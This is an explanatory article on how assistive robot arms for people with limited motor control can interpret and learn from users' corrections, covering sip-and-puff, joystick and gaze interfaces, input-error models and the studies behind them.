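# Corrections from users with limited motor control as training data for assistive robot arms

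## How users steer an assistive arm and what a correction can tell it

People with little or no use of their own arms operate an assistive robot arm to eat, drink, open doors and pick things up. The arm usually sits on the side of a power wheelchair and has six or seven joints and a gripper. A typical example is the Jaco, made by the Canadian company Kinova, which has six linked segments ending in a gripper, weighs 5.4 kg, reaches 90 cm and moves at up to 20 cm per second (*Jaco Assistive robot user guide*). *Court ruling provides robotic arm as device for Webster man with quadriplegia* (Craig, 2026) describes a user with cerebral palsy and quadriplegia who steered a Jaco with a joystick and could feed himself, shave and twist open pill bottles without an aide.

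An assistive arm mostly goes where its user steers it. Researchers want it to do more by itself, such as carrying a cup to the table, and to learn by using the user's corrections as training data. People with limited motor control can convey only limited information through these corrections, and there are many ways the robot can end up with the wrong conclusion about what they want.

### Interfaces and control modes

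Users control the Jaco with the same device that drives their wheelchair. Kinova's product page, *Robotic arm*, lists the chair's joystick, a head array and sip-and-puff. A joystick registers tilt in two directions, and a three-axis joystick also registers twist. A head array is a headrest with switches in it. Sip-and-puff is a straw with a pressure sensor that registers breath in or out. According to *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), people with quadriplegia commonly rely on sip-and-puff and mouth-operated joysticks. Some devices combine the two. In *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026), a person with limited mobility used a mouth joystick at home to steer a four-legged robot that had an arm. One breath channel switched between two ways of moving the arm, and sucking on another worked the gripper.

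Gaze trackers follow the user's eyes with a camera. *Physically Assistive Robots* (Nanavati, Ranganeni and Cakmak, 2023), a review of 87 papers, describes gaze mainly as a way to pick out the object the robot should fetch. The robot then works out the movement itself.

An assistive arm is hard to steer because it needs more numbers than the user's interface can supply at once. Placing the hand anywhere in space takes three numbers for position and three for orientation, and the gripper needs a seventh. A joystick supplies two or three numbers at a time, and a sip-and-puff straw supplies one. The user therefore controls only part of the arm's movement at a time and switches between parts, which are called control modes.

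| Interface | What the device registers | Modes needed for hand and gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Three-axis joystick | Tilt in two directions, twist | 3: translation, wrist, fingers |
| Two-axis joystick | Tilt in two directions | 4: left/right with front/back; up/down with wrist rotation; wrist orientation; fingers |
| Sip-and-puff | Breath in or out | 7: one per movement |
| Head array | Which switch the head presses | 7: one per movement |
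| Gaze tracker | Where the eyes point | None, if the user only picks an object |

A user steering the arm with a sip-and-puff straw cannot lower a cup and level it at the same time. *Intuitive sequence matching algorithm applied to a sip-and-puff control interface* (Schweitzer and Campeau-Lecours, 2020) describes the common commercial arrangement. Modes scroll past on a screen, the user puffs when the right one lights up, and then a puff or a sip moves the arm one way or the other along a single axis. A user who misses the mode loses time. Eight healthy participants finished three household tasks 30 to 42% faster when short codes of sips and puffs replaced the scrolling list. The time the arm spent moving did not measurably change, so most of the saving came from waiting less.

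Joystick users also spend time and effort on changing modes. Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa, in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, interviewed three people who used a Jaco at home every day. All three found changing modes difficult. Eating took so many separate movements that they often gave up and relied on a caregiver, and keeping track of the current mode took a lot of concentration. The same paper reports a timed study in which six able-bodied people dialled a phone, poured water and unscrewed a jar. Changing modes took 17.4% of the time, and half an hour of practice brought no significant improvement.

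Better control schemes reduce mode switching but don't eliminate it. *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the direction of the gripper to define "forward". In a comparison with standard control in 11 non-disabled participants, mode switches fell from 11.1 to 7.4 per trial, and pauses in joystick input fell from 52.7 to 31.2. Pauses are a normal part of steering, so a system that learns from joystick input should treat them as poor evidence that the user is content.

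The interface a person gets depends on which movements they still have. Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, tested a joystick, a head array and sip-and-puff with eight people with spinal cord injuries and 12 uninjured people. One injured participant had no upper-limb control and could not use the joystick. Another needed a neck brace and could not use the head array. For *Control Interface Remapping for Bias-Aware Assistive Teleoperation* (2022), researchers recruited five stroke survivors and three people with spinal cord injuries, all screened for the ability to operate a three-axis joystick. Two of the stroke survivors still could not complete the tasks, one because of severely reduced arm mobility and the other because of fatigue. Argall, in *Machine Learning for Shared Control with Assistive Machines*, adds that some users might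 accept less precise control in exchange for an interface that tires them less. An imprecise signal may therefore result from a sensible choice of interface.

Nanavati and colleagues warn against generalising from studies that involve no participants with disabilities, which made up half of the papers they reviewed. In Nejati Javaremi and Argall's comparison, the two groups operated the interfaces in much the same way, except in how often they issued joystick commands. However, with eight injured participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The groups did differ in how difficult they found the joystick and in how smoothly the robot's hand moved.

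### A cup, carried low and upright

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Freedom to Choose*, interviewed a man with a spinal cord injury in the neck, around the fourth and fifth cervical vertebrae, who could extend one wrist but could not move his fingers or control his triceps. A person with an injury at that level might steer a wheelchair-mounted arm by sip-and-puff, using hard breaths to change the control mode and soft breaths to move the arm. In the up/down mode, a soft sip lowers the hand and a soft puff raises it.

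The arm is carrying a cup of coffee from a counter to the table on its own. The user wants the cup low and upright, but the arm is holding it high and slightly tipped.

The example is close to one in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), except that the user in that paper can reach out and push the arm. Spilling is also a concern with current arms. Kinova tells Jaco users never to send the arm to its preset home position while it holds liquid, because the wrist may rotate on the way.

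### Commands, demonstrations and corrections

A command is any interface action that makes the arm move or change mode. If the user sips to lower an idle arm, the sip is a command but not a correction.

In a demonstration, the user shows the robot a whole path that does the task properly. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as independent of anything the robot has done. The learning system usually assumes that no other path would have suited the user better. A correction is an input the user gives while the robot is acting, to change what it is doing. If the input changes the robot's path from ξ to ξ + Δξ, the correction implies that the new path is better than ξ, but not that it is the best path or even a good one.

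So the same soft sip is a command when the arm is waiting and a correction when the arm is already carrying the cup.

Corrections carry less information than demonstrations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that crosses a grid towards a goal, with a rug in the way. A demonstration is evidence about both the rug and the goal, since the person could have shown a path that ended elsewhere, but a correction is evidence only about the rug, because every corrected path still ends at the goal. However, a correction takes far less effort. Demonstrating the cup's whole path with a breath-controlled straw would take a long series of mode switches, while a correction may take one breath.

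How the robot responds to that breath is a separate design decision. It can obey by lowering the cup now, and it can also learn by changing its estimate of what the user wants and acting on the new estimate afterwards. According to Losey and colleagues, most controllers for robots that people touch only obey. The arm gives way under the person's hand, then returns to its original path when the person lets go, so the person has to push again. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes the same limitation in shared control, where human and robot trade the lead and the user can change the motion for a while but not the robot's long-term behaviour.

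Losey and colleagues describe the task by its features, which are measurable aspects of the motion such as the cup's tilt or its height above the table. Each feature has a weight, which the robot adjusts to learn from corrections. The list of weights, θ, is the robot's estimate of the user's objective. When the user pushes the arm towards the table, the robot raises the weight on staying low and replans the rest of the motion. A robot that has learned to stay close to one table will also stay close to a second.

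Applying a correction to later movements is useful to someone for whom every correction takes breath and attention, but the robot can learn the wrong lesson. If the user lowered the cup only to pass under a shelf, a robot that learns from the correction will carry the next cup too low until the user takes more breath to correct it again. A robot that only obeys commands would not make this mistake. Argall asks for a learning rate fast enough to be useful but slow enough that the user can still predict what the robot will do.

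### From preference to inference

Between the user's wish and the robot's conclusion lie five links:

preference → intended movement → intended command → measured command → robot motion → robot's inference

The robot has direct access only to the measured command and its own motion. Each link can fail separately.

People do not always attempt the movement they would like best. Herlant and colleagues had 15 people recruited online steer a simulated robot across a map, with one key to switch between vertical and horizontal movement. On one map, the shortest route ran through a diagonal tunnel that needed many mode changes. Nearly everyone took it when mode changes were instant, but some people took a longer route when each change had a one-second delay. Similarly, the user with the cup may lower it and leave it tipped, because levelling it means switching to a wrist mode and back.

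The user then has to translate the intended movement into a command, and errors at this step often come from forgetting which mode the arm is in. Kinova employees told Herlant and colleagues that not remembering the mode can be "a real nightmare" for users. If a user believes the arm is in up/down mode when it is in wrist mode, a perfectly executed soft sip will tip the coffee further.

Even when a user chooses the right command, the interface may record a different one. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) distinguishes the action a person intends from the one the device records. With a sip-and-puff device, the two can easily differ because breath is hard to regulate and the same straw controls both motion and mode switching. Fatigue, stress and saliva in the straw make the problem worse. For example, if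 a user means to sip softly but sips hard, the device switches modes instead of moving the arm.

The arm may not carry out the command that the interface registered. Kinova notes that the Jaco sometimes responds differently to a command because its software avoids collisions and positions the joints cannot reach. Shared control also changes the user's command deliberately. In a common scheme that Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) describe in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, the arm executes (1 − α) times the user's command plus α times the robot's own. If α is 0.7 and the user commands 10 cm per second downward while the robot's plan is to stay level, the cup sinks at 3 cm per second. A learning system that used only the arm's motion would underestimate how strongly the user was correcting it.

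In the last step, the robot infers what the user wants from the correction. Losey and colleagues found that people correcting an arm with many joints rarely change only what they care about. Someone who pushes the cup down may also tilt it, and a robot that treats every part of the push as deliberate will learn that the user likes the cup tilted. This is unintended learning, a change in the robot's estimate that the user did not mean to cause.

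These failures can produce the same correction. Suppose the cup ends up lower but still tipped. The user may not mind the tilt, may have found changing modes too much trouble, or may have tried to fix it but the straw misread the breath. These explanations call for different changes to θ, or for none, and the cup's final position doesn't show which is right.

### A model of an imperfect chooser

To draw conclusions from a correction, the robot needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people pick better options exponentially more often than worse ones:

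P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The reward is how good the user considers the option. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the user picks the better option. Dividing the expression by its sum over everything the user could have done, called the choice set, gives a probability. Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot usually has to guess the choice set and may guess wrong.

If two options have rewards of 1 and 0, the probability of choosing the better one is exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1). This is 50% at β = 0, 73% at β = 1, and 99.3% at β = 5. The probability depends only on the product of β and the difference in reward, so a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards.

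The robot applies Bayes' rule to the model to infer the user's preference from a correction. Suppose the user is equally likely to want the cup low or high, and the preferred height is worth 1 and the other 0. The user then lowers the cup once. With β set to 1, the robot now assigns "low" a probability of 73%, which rises to 88% after a second, independent correction in the same direction. With β set to 5, the first correction alone raises the probability to 99.3%.

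If that first correction was a slip, the second robot is almost certain of something false. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) shows that setting β too high is particularly harmful to this kind of inference.

The formula also assumes that mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, because a large difference in reward makes the worse option very unlikely. That is plausible for a person choosing between two paths, but not for errors caused by saliva in a straw, which is just as likely when the coffee is hot and a mistake matters more. Suppose one breath in ten registers as its opposite, whatever the user wants. Then, starting from even odds, a single measured sip can justify at most 90% confidence that the user wants the cup low, however rational the user is. Gopinath and colleagues therefore represent such errors with a separate input distortion model,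 which gives the probability of each measured command given each intended command and is estimated separately for each user.

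## Recovering the command the user meant to give

A robot that learns from corrections must first work out which command the user meant to give, and with a sip-and-puff straw this is often unclear. The straw measures breath pressure on a continuous scale. *Interface-Aware Trajectory Reconstruction of Limited Demonstrations for Robot Learning* (Barsoum, Nejati Javaremi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical clinical setup, in which software divides that scale into four commands: hard sip, soft sip, soft puff and hard puff. A soft puff that is slightly too strong crosses a threshold and counts as a hard one.

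Gopinath and colleagues built a system that uses the measured command to infer the action the user wanted. It models the user with three sets of probabilities and combines them using Bayes' rule.

### How a wanted action becomes a measured command

The model begins with what the user wants the arm to do next. A sip-and-puff user has four possible actions: move one way along the current axis, move the other way, switch to the next mode, or switch to the previous one. The user's control policy, P(a | s), is the probability that the user wants action a in situation s, which includes the user's goal. It is separate from the robot's own policy. A user's choices become more predictable with practice, while a beginner's may be close to random.

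The user then has to remember which breath produces the action. The internal map, P(i | a), is the probability that a user who wants action a intends command i. A user who mixes up hard and soft puffs has a faulty internal map, even with perfect breath control. The last component is the input distortion model already described, P(m | i), which is the probability of measuring command m when the user intends command i.

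Most models of a person steering a robot leave out the internal map and the distortion, and take the measured command as the action the user wanted. Gopinath and colleagues put them back with this formula:

P(a | m) ∝ P(a) × Σᵢ P(m | i) × P(i | a)

P(a) is the prior probability, before the breath is observed, that the user wants action a. It comes from averaging the control policy over the situations the user might have in mind. The sum covers every command the user could have intended, so it allows for both the user choosing the wrong breath and the straw misreading the right one.

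### A hard puff that may have been a soft one

Suppose the arm is in up/down mode, where a soft puff raises the hand and a hard puff switches mode. The user's soft puffs register as hard 15% of the time, and their hard puffs register correctly 85% of the time. The user never confuses the two. Based on the situation, the robot estimates a 90% chance that the user wants movement and a 10% chance that they want a mode switch.

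Out of 100 puffs, the user intends 90 as soft, and 13.5 of these register as hard. The user intends the other ten as hard, and 8.5 of these register as hard. When the straw registers a hard puff, the probability that the user wanted movement is therefore

(0.9 × 0.15) / (0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.85) = 0.135 / 0.22 = 0.61

The device reads 85% of puffs correctly, but this reading is probably wrong because the user rarely wants to switch. The answer depends heavily on the prior. If movement and switching had been equally likely beforehand, the probability that the user meant movement would be only 0.15. The two explanations are equally likely when the prior for movement is 0.85. The prior matters even more when the user's internal map is unreliable. If the user picks the wrong puff one time in ten, the probability of movement rises from 0.61 to 0.72.

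Gopinath and colleagues' system takes the most probable action and looks up the command that should produce it. If the measured command matches, the system passes it through. If not, it calculates the entropy of the action probabilities, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The system intervenes only if the entropy is below a preset threshold, and otherwise passes the measured command through unchanged. In the example, the entropy is 0.96 bits out of a maximum of 1, so a low threshold would let the hard puff through and the arm would switch mode.

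A more lenient threshold could lower the error count while overriding commands the user meant to give. Replacing every measured hard puff with a soft one would reduce the errors in this example from 15 in 100 puffs to 10, but those 10 would be all of the user's deliberate mode switches. As long as the prior stayed the same, the user could never leave up/down mode. Corrections are especially likely to be overridden in this way because users tend to make them when the robot has misjudged what they want.

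### Measuring one person's errors

Gopinath and colleagues estimate the internal map and the distortion model with two prompted tests.

For the internal map, participants first learn the possible actions, the four breaths, and which breath goes with which action. They then see a picture of an action on a screen and have five seconds to select the matching breath. They complete six blocks of these trials, with a refresher between blocks, and repeat the training and the test until they reach a minimum proficiency. Gopinath (2022), in *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics*, explains that the time limit is meant to include the effect of stress on memory.

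For the distortion model, the screen shows the name of a breath, such as "Soft Puff", and the participant has five seconds to produce it through the straw, without feedback. The 15% in the example is the share of "Soft Puff" prompts that register as hard puffs. Since the prompt specifies the breath, a wrong reading can't come from forgetting which breath does what. Separating the two kinds of error is useful because practice may correct a faulty internal map, while misread breaths may require different pressure thresholds.

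Each calibration prompt requires a breath from the user, so data will be scarce. If a user makes 20 soft puffs and three register as hard, the estimate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 38%. Over that range, the probability of movement in the example runs from about 0.25 to 0.80. Treating the 15% as exact would greatly overstate the certainty of the robot's conclusions.

Simulations in Gopinath's dissertation compare the two kinds of error by adding a proportion of random choices to the user's internal map and a proportion of random readings to the device. With the map's randomness at 0.1, the system identified the intended command at least 93% of the time, even when the device's randomness was 0.7. With the map's randomness at 0.7, accuracy fell to between 36% and 74%, and the system stopped intervening.

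However, the simulated users followed a policy with one best action in every situation, and the system had access to that policy. This probably explains why it handled badly distorted breaths so well. A robot that is still learning what the user wants would not have such a policy to rely on.

### Tremor, spasm and fatigue

In *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation*, Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall name tremor and spasticity (involuntary muscle tightening) among the physical causes of errors in the signal. They note that earlier work mostly deals with noisy input by smoothing out its rapid fluctuations.

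Smoothing works well for tremor, which pushes a joystick back and forth around the direction the user wants, so much of the error averages out. It does little for a spasm, which can push the stick hard in one direction and hold it there, so that even the smoothed signal looks like a deliberate command. A learning system that treats larger corrections as stronger evidence would then give the spasm more weight than the smaller corrections the user meant to make.

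Fatigue changes the error rates. A tired user's hard puffs may no longer reach the threshold, so the arm moves when the user wanted to switch mode. Gopinath acknowledges that the model assumes the user's internal map stays the same, even though tiredness or saliva collecting in the straw can change the distortion during a session. The dissertation suggests either updating the model as new data arrive or estimating the user's fatigue and skill along with their intentions. Both would be difficult at home, where nobody tells the robot which breath the user was attempting. If a user starts sending more hard puffs, they may be tiring, or they may want to change mode more often.

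Head-worn sensors have a different problem, because users also move their heads to watch the arm. Turning to look at the cup can register as a command, and a head movement that stops a little late can carry the arm past its target. To account for the first error, the model must include the possibility that the user intended no command. The four-breath version lacks this option, so it would interpret even a cough as an intended command. Gaze trackers can also register unintended commands, since people look at things they do not want to select.

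Errors in the user's signal depend on the interface as well as the user's body. According to Gopinath and colleagues, an earlier study by Nejati Javaremi, Young and Argall (2019) found that the type of interface significantly affected the signal's timing, brief noise and accuracy. Gopinath and colleagues ran a pilot study with a joystick, a head array and sip-and-puff, in which people followed a path and responded to prompts in computer games. When the researchers restricted the joystick and head array to the sip-and-puff control scheme, the differences between the interfaces largely disappeared, and people did worse with the joystick and head array than they had without the restriction. An error rate is therefore specific to a person, device and control scheme, and changing any of them calls for a new calibration.

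### Blocking and correcting in a simulated task

Gopinath and colleagues tested two ways of intervening when the system classifies a command as unintended. The system can block the command (filtering) or replace it with its estimate of the command the user meant to give (correcting).

Ten people used sip-and-puff to steer a point on a screen. The point could move along two axes and rotate, one mode at a time. They had 50 seconds to follow a set path to a goal. Each person did 12 trials with no assistance, 12 with filtering and 12 with correcting, for 360 trials in total.

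The researchers did not report whether any of the ten participants had a motor impairment. Elsewhere in the dissertation, Gopinath identifies participants who have spinal cord injuries, which suggests that these ten were uninjured. The study is therefore weak evidence about the system's intended users, whose errors may be larger and less regular.

Correcting worked best, with shorter trials than filtering or no assistance, nearly everyone completing all of them, and participants reporting a lower workload. Filtering made trials longer than no assistance did. The three modes were arranged in a circle, so two switches in the wrong direction led to the same mode as one in the right direction. Unassisted users could therefore reach the mode they wanted by repeating their mistake, but the filter blocked the mistake every time. Gopinath and colleagues add that users may have needed time to think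 about which breath would work. Participants still rated filtering as easier and more efficient than no assistance.

In successful trials, both kinds of assistance kept mode switches to five, the minimum possible, while unassisted users made up to three times as many. The test made this easier because the path was fixed in advance, so only one action was correct at each moment and the system could block or replace any other. At home, a user might switch modes for a reason the system doesn't account for.

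Gopinath mentions in passing that some participants changed how they steered once they realised that the system would turn even a wrong command into the right one. Gopinath worries that they would lose skill, but this is also the most important observation for training data, because if any breath will do, their breaths are no longer evidence of what they want. A log of the corrected commands would show flawless steering even if the user had stopped trying to steer. Gopinath suggests switching off correction from time to time, which would also give the robot some commands that users had to choose for themselves.

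### Two people with spinal cord injuries and a real arm

In 2023, Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall applied the method to a seven-joint Jaco arm. The task was to fetch a cup from a shelf and put it down in a confined space on a table. This time the researchers could not give the robot the user's control policy, so they replaced it with a safety check and some simple timing rules.

The system first predicts where the measured command would take the robot's hand. If the hand would not hit a known object, the system passes the command through unchanged. If it would, the system treats the command as unintended and gives that action a probability of zero. The other actions start out equally likely. The previous action becomes more likely if the new command followed it quickly or if the previous command moved the arm, and less likely after a long pause. The system then infers the intended command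 from the user's internal map and distortion model. It carries out that command if its confidence is high enough and otherwise blocks the input.

The 2020 system passes doubtful commands through, which leaves the user in charge and can do no harm when the robot is a point on a screen. The 2023 system controls an arm that can hit a shelf, so it blocks doubtful commands that look unsafe.

The 2023 system can override the user at fairly low confidence, though, because its entropy threshold was 0.9 of the maximum. With two possible actions, 68% confidence in one would be enough, or about 50% with four actions if the remaining probability were evenly spread.

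Two people with spinal cord injuries in the neck tested the system. One was a 40-year-old woman who had driven a powered wheelchair with a joystick for 20 years. The other was a 58-year-old man who did not use a powered wheelchair but enjoyed video games. Each made two attempts with assistance and two without.

| Participant | Assistance | Attempts completed | Collisions | Mode switches | Time (seconds) |
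|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 40 | No | 2 of 2 | 0, 2 | 34, 49 | 119, 167 |
| Woman, 40 | Yes | 2 of 2 | 0, 0 | 33, 61 | 124, 149 |
| Man, 58 | No | 1 of 2 | 5, 6 | 135, 126 | 455, 528 |
| Man, 58 | Yes | 1 of 2 | 0, 0 | 171, 206 | 350, 351 |

The clearest result is that collisions fell from 13 to none. However, any system that stops commands it predicts will cause a collision would be expected to achieve this, whether or not it correctly infers the intended command. The man's attempts became almost 30% shorter, but he still completed only one of two, and the woman's times barely changed.

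Mode switches increased for both participants, on average by 13% for the woman and 44% for the man. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues suggest that the system may have made some of these switches itself as corrections, or may have guessed wrongly what the user wanted. Correct switches by the system would have saved the user effort, while the user would have had to undo switches that came from a wrong guess. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from a log that doesn't record whether the user or the system caused each switch.

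The researchers conclude that the system reduces mental load, but the evidence is weak. On a 100-point scale, workload scores fell only from 52.3 to 49.5 for the woman and from 8.8 to 8.6 for the man. Both participants also found the robot obstructive and were sometimes confused about what it was doing. Both had spinal cord injuries, but the woman normally used a joystick and the man had no powered wheelchair, so the study did not test anyone who already relied on a straw.

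Calibration was another problem. In the test of the internal map, participants watched the robot perform an action and had to identify the breath that would produce it. The woman had done well in training, but this test confused her, and the resulting models of her internal map and breath control were noisy. She still completed the cup task on all four attempts. The test may have measured her confusion about the questions more than her ability to steer.

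A confusing test can lead the robot to overrule a competent user more often. In the earlier example, assuming that the user picked the wrong puff one time in ten raised the probability of movement from 0.61 to 0.72, and three times in ten would raise it to 0.84. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues recommend tests that resemble real use of the arm, without spoken answers. One could also compare the calibrated error rates with how well the person steers, and distrust the calibration if they don't match.

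*Interface-level Intent Inference for Environment-agnostic Robot Teleoperation Assistance* (Loke and Argall, 2025) describes a newer system that learns to recognise intended commands directly, so it doesn't need to know the user's control policy. It uses a small neural network trained on how people operate a sip-and-puff device. The network can pick up patterns over time, which the 2020 formula misses because it treats each measured command separately. It also needs no information about the robot, the task or the surroundings. People with spinal cord injuries used the system to steer a seven-joint arm, had fewer collisions, and preferred it to the standard methods for ease and intuitiveness.

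Interpreting breaths independently of the task also helps when a robot learns from corrections. A system that uses the robot's expectations to interpret a breath tends to favor the command the robot already expected. A network that relies on how the person operates the straw is less prone to this bias, though users' preference for a system doesn't show how often it identified the command they intended.

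### Recovered commands as training data

An assistance system has to choose one command immediately, but a learning system can retain several candidates. The learning system loses information if it treats the assistance system's choice as the command the user meant.

Suppose the arm is carrying the cup slightly tipped, and the robot assigns probability 0.5 to the user minding the tilt. Levelling the cup requires a switch to wrist mode. A user who doesn't mind the tilt wants movement with probability 0.9 and a mode switch with probability 0.1, as before. A user who does mind wants movement with probability 0.4 and a mode switch with probability 0.6. The straw then registers a hard puff.

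With the same error rates as before, the probability of a hard reading is 22% if the user doesn't mind the tilt and 57% if they do. A hard reading therefore raises the probability that the user minds from 50% to 72%.

Now suppose the assistance software assumes that the user doesn't mind the tilt. It calculates a 61% probability that the user wanted movement, replaces the hard puff with a soft one, and passes "the user wanted movement" to the learning system. Wanting movement is more typical of a user who doesn't mind the tilt, so the probability that the user minds falls to 31%. The same breath now counts as evidence for the opposite conclusion, which makes the robot even more likely to reinterpret the next one.

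To avoid this, the learning system can start from the measured command and consider every action that might have led to it:

P(θ | m) ∝ P(θ) × Σₐ P(m | a) × P(a | θ)

Here θ is the robot's estimate of what the user wants from the task, and P(m | a) combines the user's internal map and distortion model. The robot's expectations, P(θ), are used only to interpret the command, not also to change it beforehand. In practice, the robot has to store the measured command, the user's error rates at the time, and any change the assistance made. It can then decide separately whether to learn from the input.

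Records of the arm's movement can't replace this information. If the system blocks a command, the arm doesn't move, and the user appears to have given no correction. Commands that pass the 2023 safety check may also be slips. If a user tries to lower the cup with a soft sip and the straw registers a hard one, the arm changes mode without moving, so the check predicts no collision and lets the error through. The check was designed to protect the user and the furniture, so passing it doesn't show that a command was the one the user meant to give.

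Barsoum and colleagues address a related problem, which is that even perfectly executed commands reflect the limits of the interface. A sip-and-puff user has to move the robot's hand sideways and then down, so a robot that copies the demonstration will also move in steps. Their algorithm splits a demonstration wherever the control mode changes and merges neighbouring pieces into one movement. It does not merge a piece in which the hand came close to an obstacle or the gripper was opening or closing.

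The algorithm also accounts for the person's input device. If someone with a two-axis joystick moves along one axis and then the other, the algorithm keeps the movements in that order, because the person could have moved diagonally. If the person used sip-and-puff, it merges the two movements, because that device doesn't allow diagonal movement.

Across six household-style tasks, the reconstructed movements took 33% less time than the originals for sip-and-puff and 26% less for the joystick. Ordinary smoothing saved no time. However, one of the researchers gave all the demonstrations, and even this expert managed only one successful pour by sip-and-puff in up to 20 attempts. Some robot policies trained on the reconstructed movements also failed because they pushed the arm past its joint limits. All three tasks tried on a Jaco arm, whose joints turn freely, succeeded.

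*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) has the same goal and uses a mode-switching joystick. It reports that a real arm finished its task in 12 seconds, ten times faster than with a policy that imitated the demonstrations directly.

A user may have a good reason to make two movements separately even when combining them would be faster, such as when carrying a cup to the sink and then tipping it. Barsoum and colleagues' algorithm can't tell whether a sip-and-puff user chose to separate the movements or had to because of the straw, and they leave this problem to future work.

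Their method of removing slips raises a similar difficulty. The algorithm deletes any stretch in a control mode that lasts less than about a second, on the assumption that the user selected the mode by accident. That is reasonable for a half-minute demonstration. But if a user switches to wrist mode, levels the cup with one quick sip and switches straight back, the algorithm could delete the whole correction.

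## Reading corrections from gaze

Someone who cannot use a joystick or a sip-and-puff straw may still be able to direct a robot arm with their eyes. But they also use their eyes to watch the arm, so the gaze data contains both requests and ordinary looking. A system that learns from gaze has to separate the two before it can count any look as a correction.

### What an eye tracker measures

In *Eye-Hand Behavior in Human-Robot Shared Manipulation*, Aronson, Santini and colleagues (2018) used a head-worn tracker with two cameras, one filming the eye and the other the scene in front of the wearer. To calibrate it, the wearer looks at specific points, and software fits a formula that converts the pupil's position into a position in the scene image. Another program then has to work out which object is at that position.

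The gaze dot stays roughly still during a fixation, which typically lasts 100 to 500 milliseconds. It then jumps elsewhere in a saccade, which takes 20 to 200 milliseconds. People make saccades by reflex, even while trying to keep looking at one thing. When they follow a moving object, such as a cup in the robot's hand, their eyes move smoothly.

Calibration gets worse if the tracker slips, and eyelashes, eyelid shape and makeup also affect the data. Aronson and colleagues had 24 able-bodied people steer an arm with a joystick to spear food, and only 36% of the trials met their standard for gaze quality. Researchers can exclude the other trials, but someone who relies on gaze to eat still needs the arm to work when the gaze data are poor.

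If an eye tracker has a constant error that places every estimated gaze point 3 cm too far left, a look at the cup may register as a look at the jug beside it. Aronson and Admoni (2019), in *Semantic Gaze Labeling for Human-Robot Shared Manipulation*, avoid this problem by comparing the jump between two fixations with the relative positions of known objects. A constant error shifts both fixations equally, so the jump keeps its length and direction. This method identified objects more reliably than matching positions did.

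An input distortion model can describe both misread breaths and eye-tracking errors. But gaze is ambiguous even when it is tracked perfectly, because most looks are not meant as commands.

### Looking without asking

People use their eyes to gather information for a movement, then to start and supervise it, according to the review *Gaze-based intention estimation*. Aronson and colleagues saw the same in their food-spearing task. In 76% of trials, participants looked at the food before moving the robot. While moving the fork sideways or forwards, they often glanced back at the food to check the alignment. But they looked at the plate in the second before a joystick movement only 14% of the time, so gaze was a good clue to which object mattered but not to when the person wanted the robot to move.

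If the user with the coffee looks at the cup for a second, they may want the arm to stop, or they may be checking for spills or judging the distance to the table. Even if the look is a request, it gives little detail. *Intent at a Glance* (Tay, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that gaze supplies only a point, which makes orientation hard to specify. A user can select the cup by looking at it, but can't ask that way for it to be upright.

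Gaze can still supplement another interface. Joystick input shows which direction the robot's hand should move, while gaze can show where it should end up. In *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, Aronson and Admoni found that joystick input predicts people's goals well when they steer roughly optimally, but less well when the interface forces them to switch modes. A second source of evidence is most useful when users have to switch modes.

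### Selecting by dwelling

If every look selected something, the user could not look around a room without triggering the robot. Designers call this the Midas touch problem. The usual remedy is a dwell threshold, which treats a look as a selection only after the eyes have stayed in one place for a set time.

A longer threshold prevents false selections but makes deliberate ones slower and more tiring. To estimate both effects, suppose a user makes 60 glances a minute to inspect things, and the lengths of these glances are exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.3 seconds. Suppose also that during each half-second of deliberate staring, the eyes have a 10% chance of jumping away, which restarts the timer.

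| Dwell threshold | False selections | Deliberate looks that work first time | Average time to select |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 11 per minute | 90% | 0.6 seconds |
| 1 second | 2 per minute | 81% | 1.2 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 1 in 13 minutes | 66% | 2.6 seconds |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why no single threshold suits everyone. For a user whose eyes jump away 30% of the time, because of fatigue or an eye-movement impairment, a two-second look would succeed on the first try in only 24% of cases, and completing one would take 5.3 seconds on average. The calculation also overstates how well long thresholds work, because a user who watches a full cup all the way to the table may look at it for ten seconds without asking for anything.

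Tay and colleagues set a two-second fixation threshold for GAMMA, a system that guesses a task from what the user looks at. If the user looks at a plant and then at a tray, a model trained on images and text infers that the plant should go on the tray, and the arm moves it there. GAMMA took less than half as much of the user's time as a gaze-operated control panel, but participants preferred the panel because it gave them a greater sense of control. Gaze determined what the arm did next but did not change the system's later behaviour. GAMMA is intended for people with physical disabilities, some of whom might find a two-second fixation difficult.

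Another remedy is to confirm the user's selection with visual cues, as Lin and Sang (2025) do with a headset in *RaycastGrasp*. They report that the system recognised intentions and objects correctly more than 88% of the time.

A separate trigger can remove the need to stare. In *Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026), the user looks at an object and speaks a keyword. Software then tracks the object until the next keyword, so the user can look elsewhere. For someone who cannot speak, a switch or a puff of air could replace the keyword.

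The keyword selects a target for a learned policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into a humanoid robot's movements. Across 15 tasks with 50 trials each, the robot succeeded 83.5% of the time. The best alternative, which located the target from a verbal description, succeeded 41.5% of the time.

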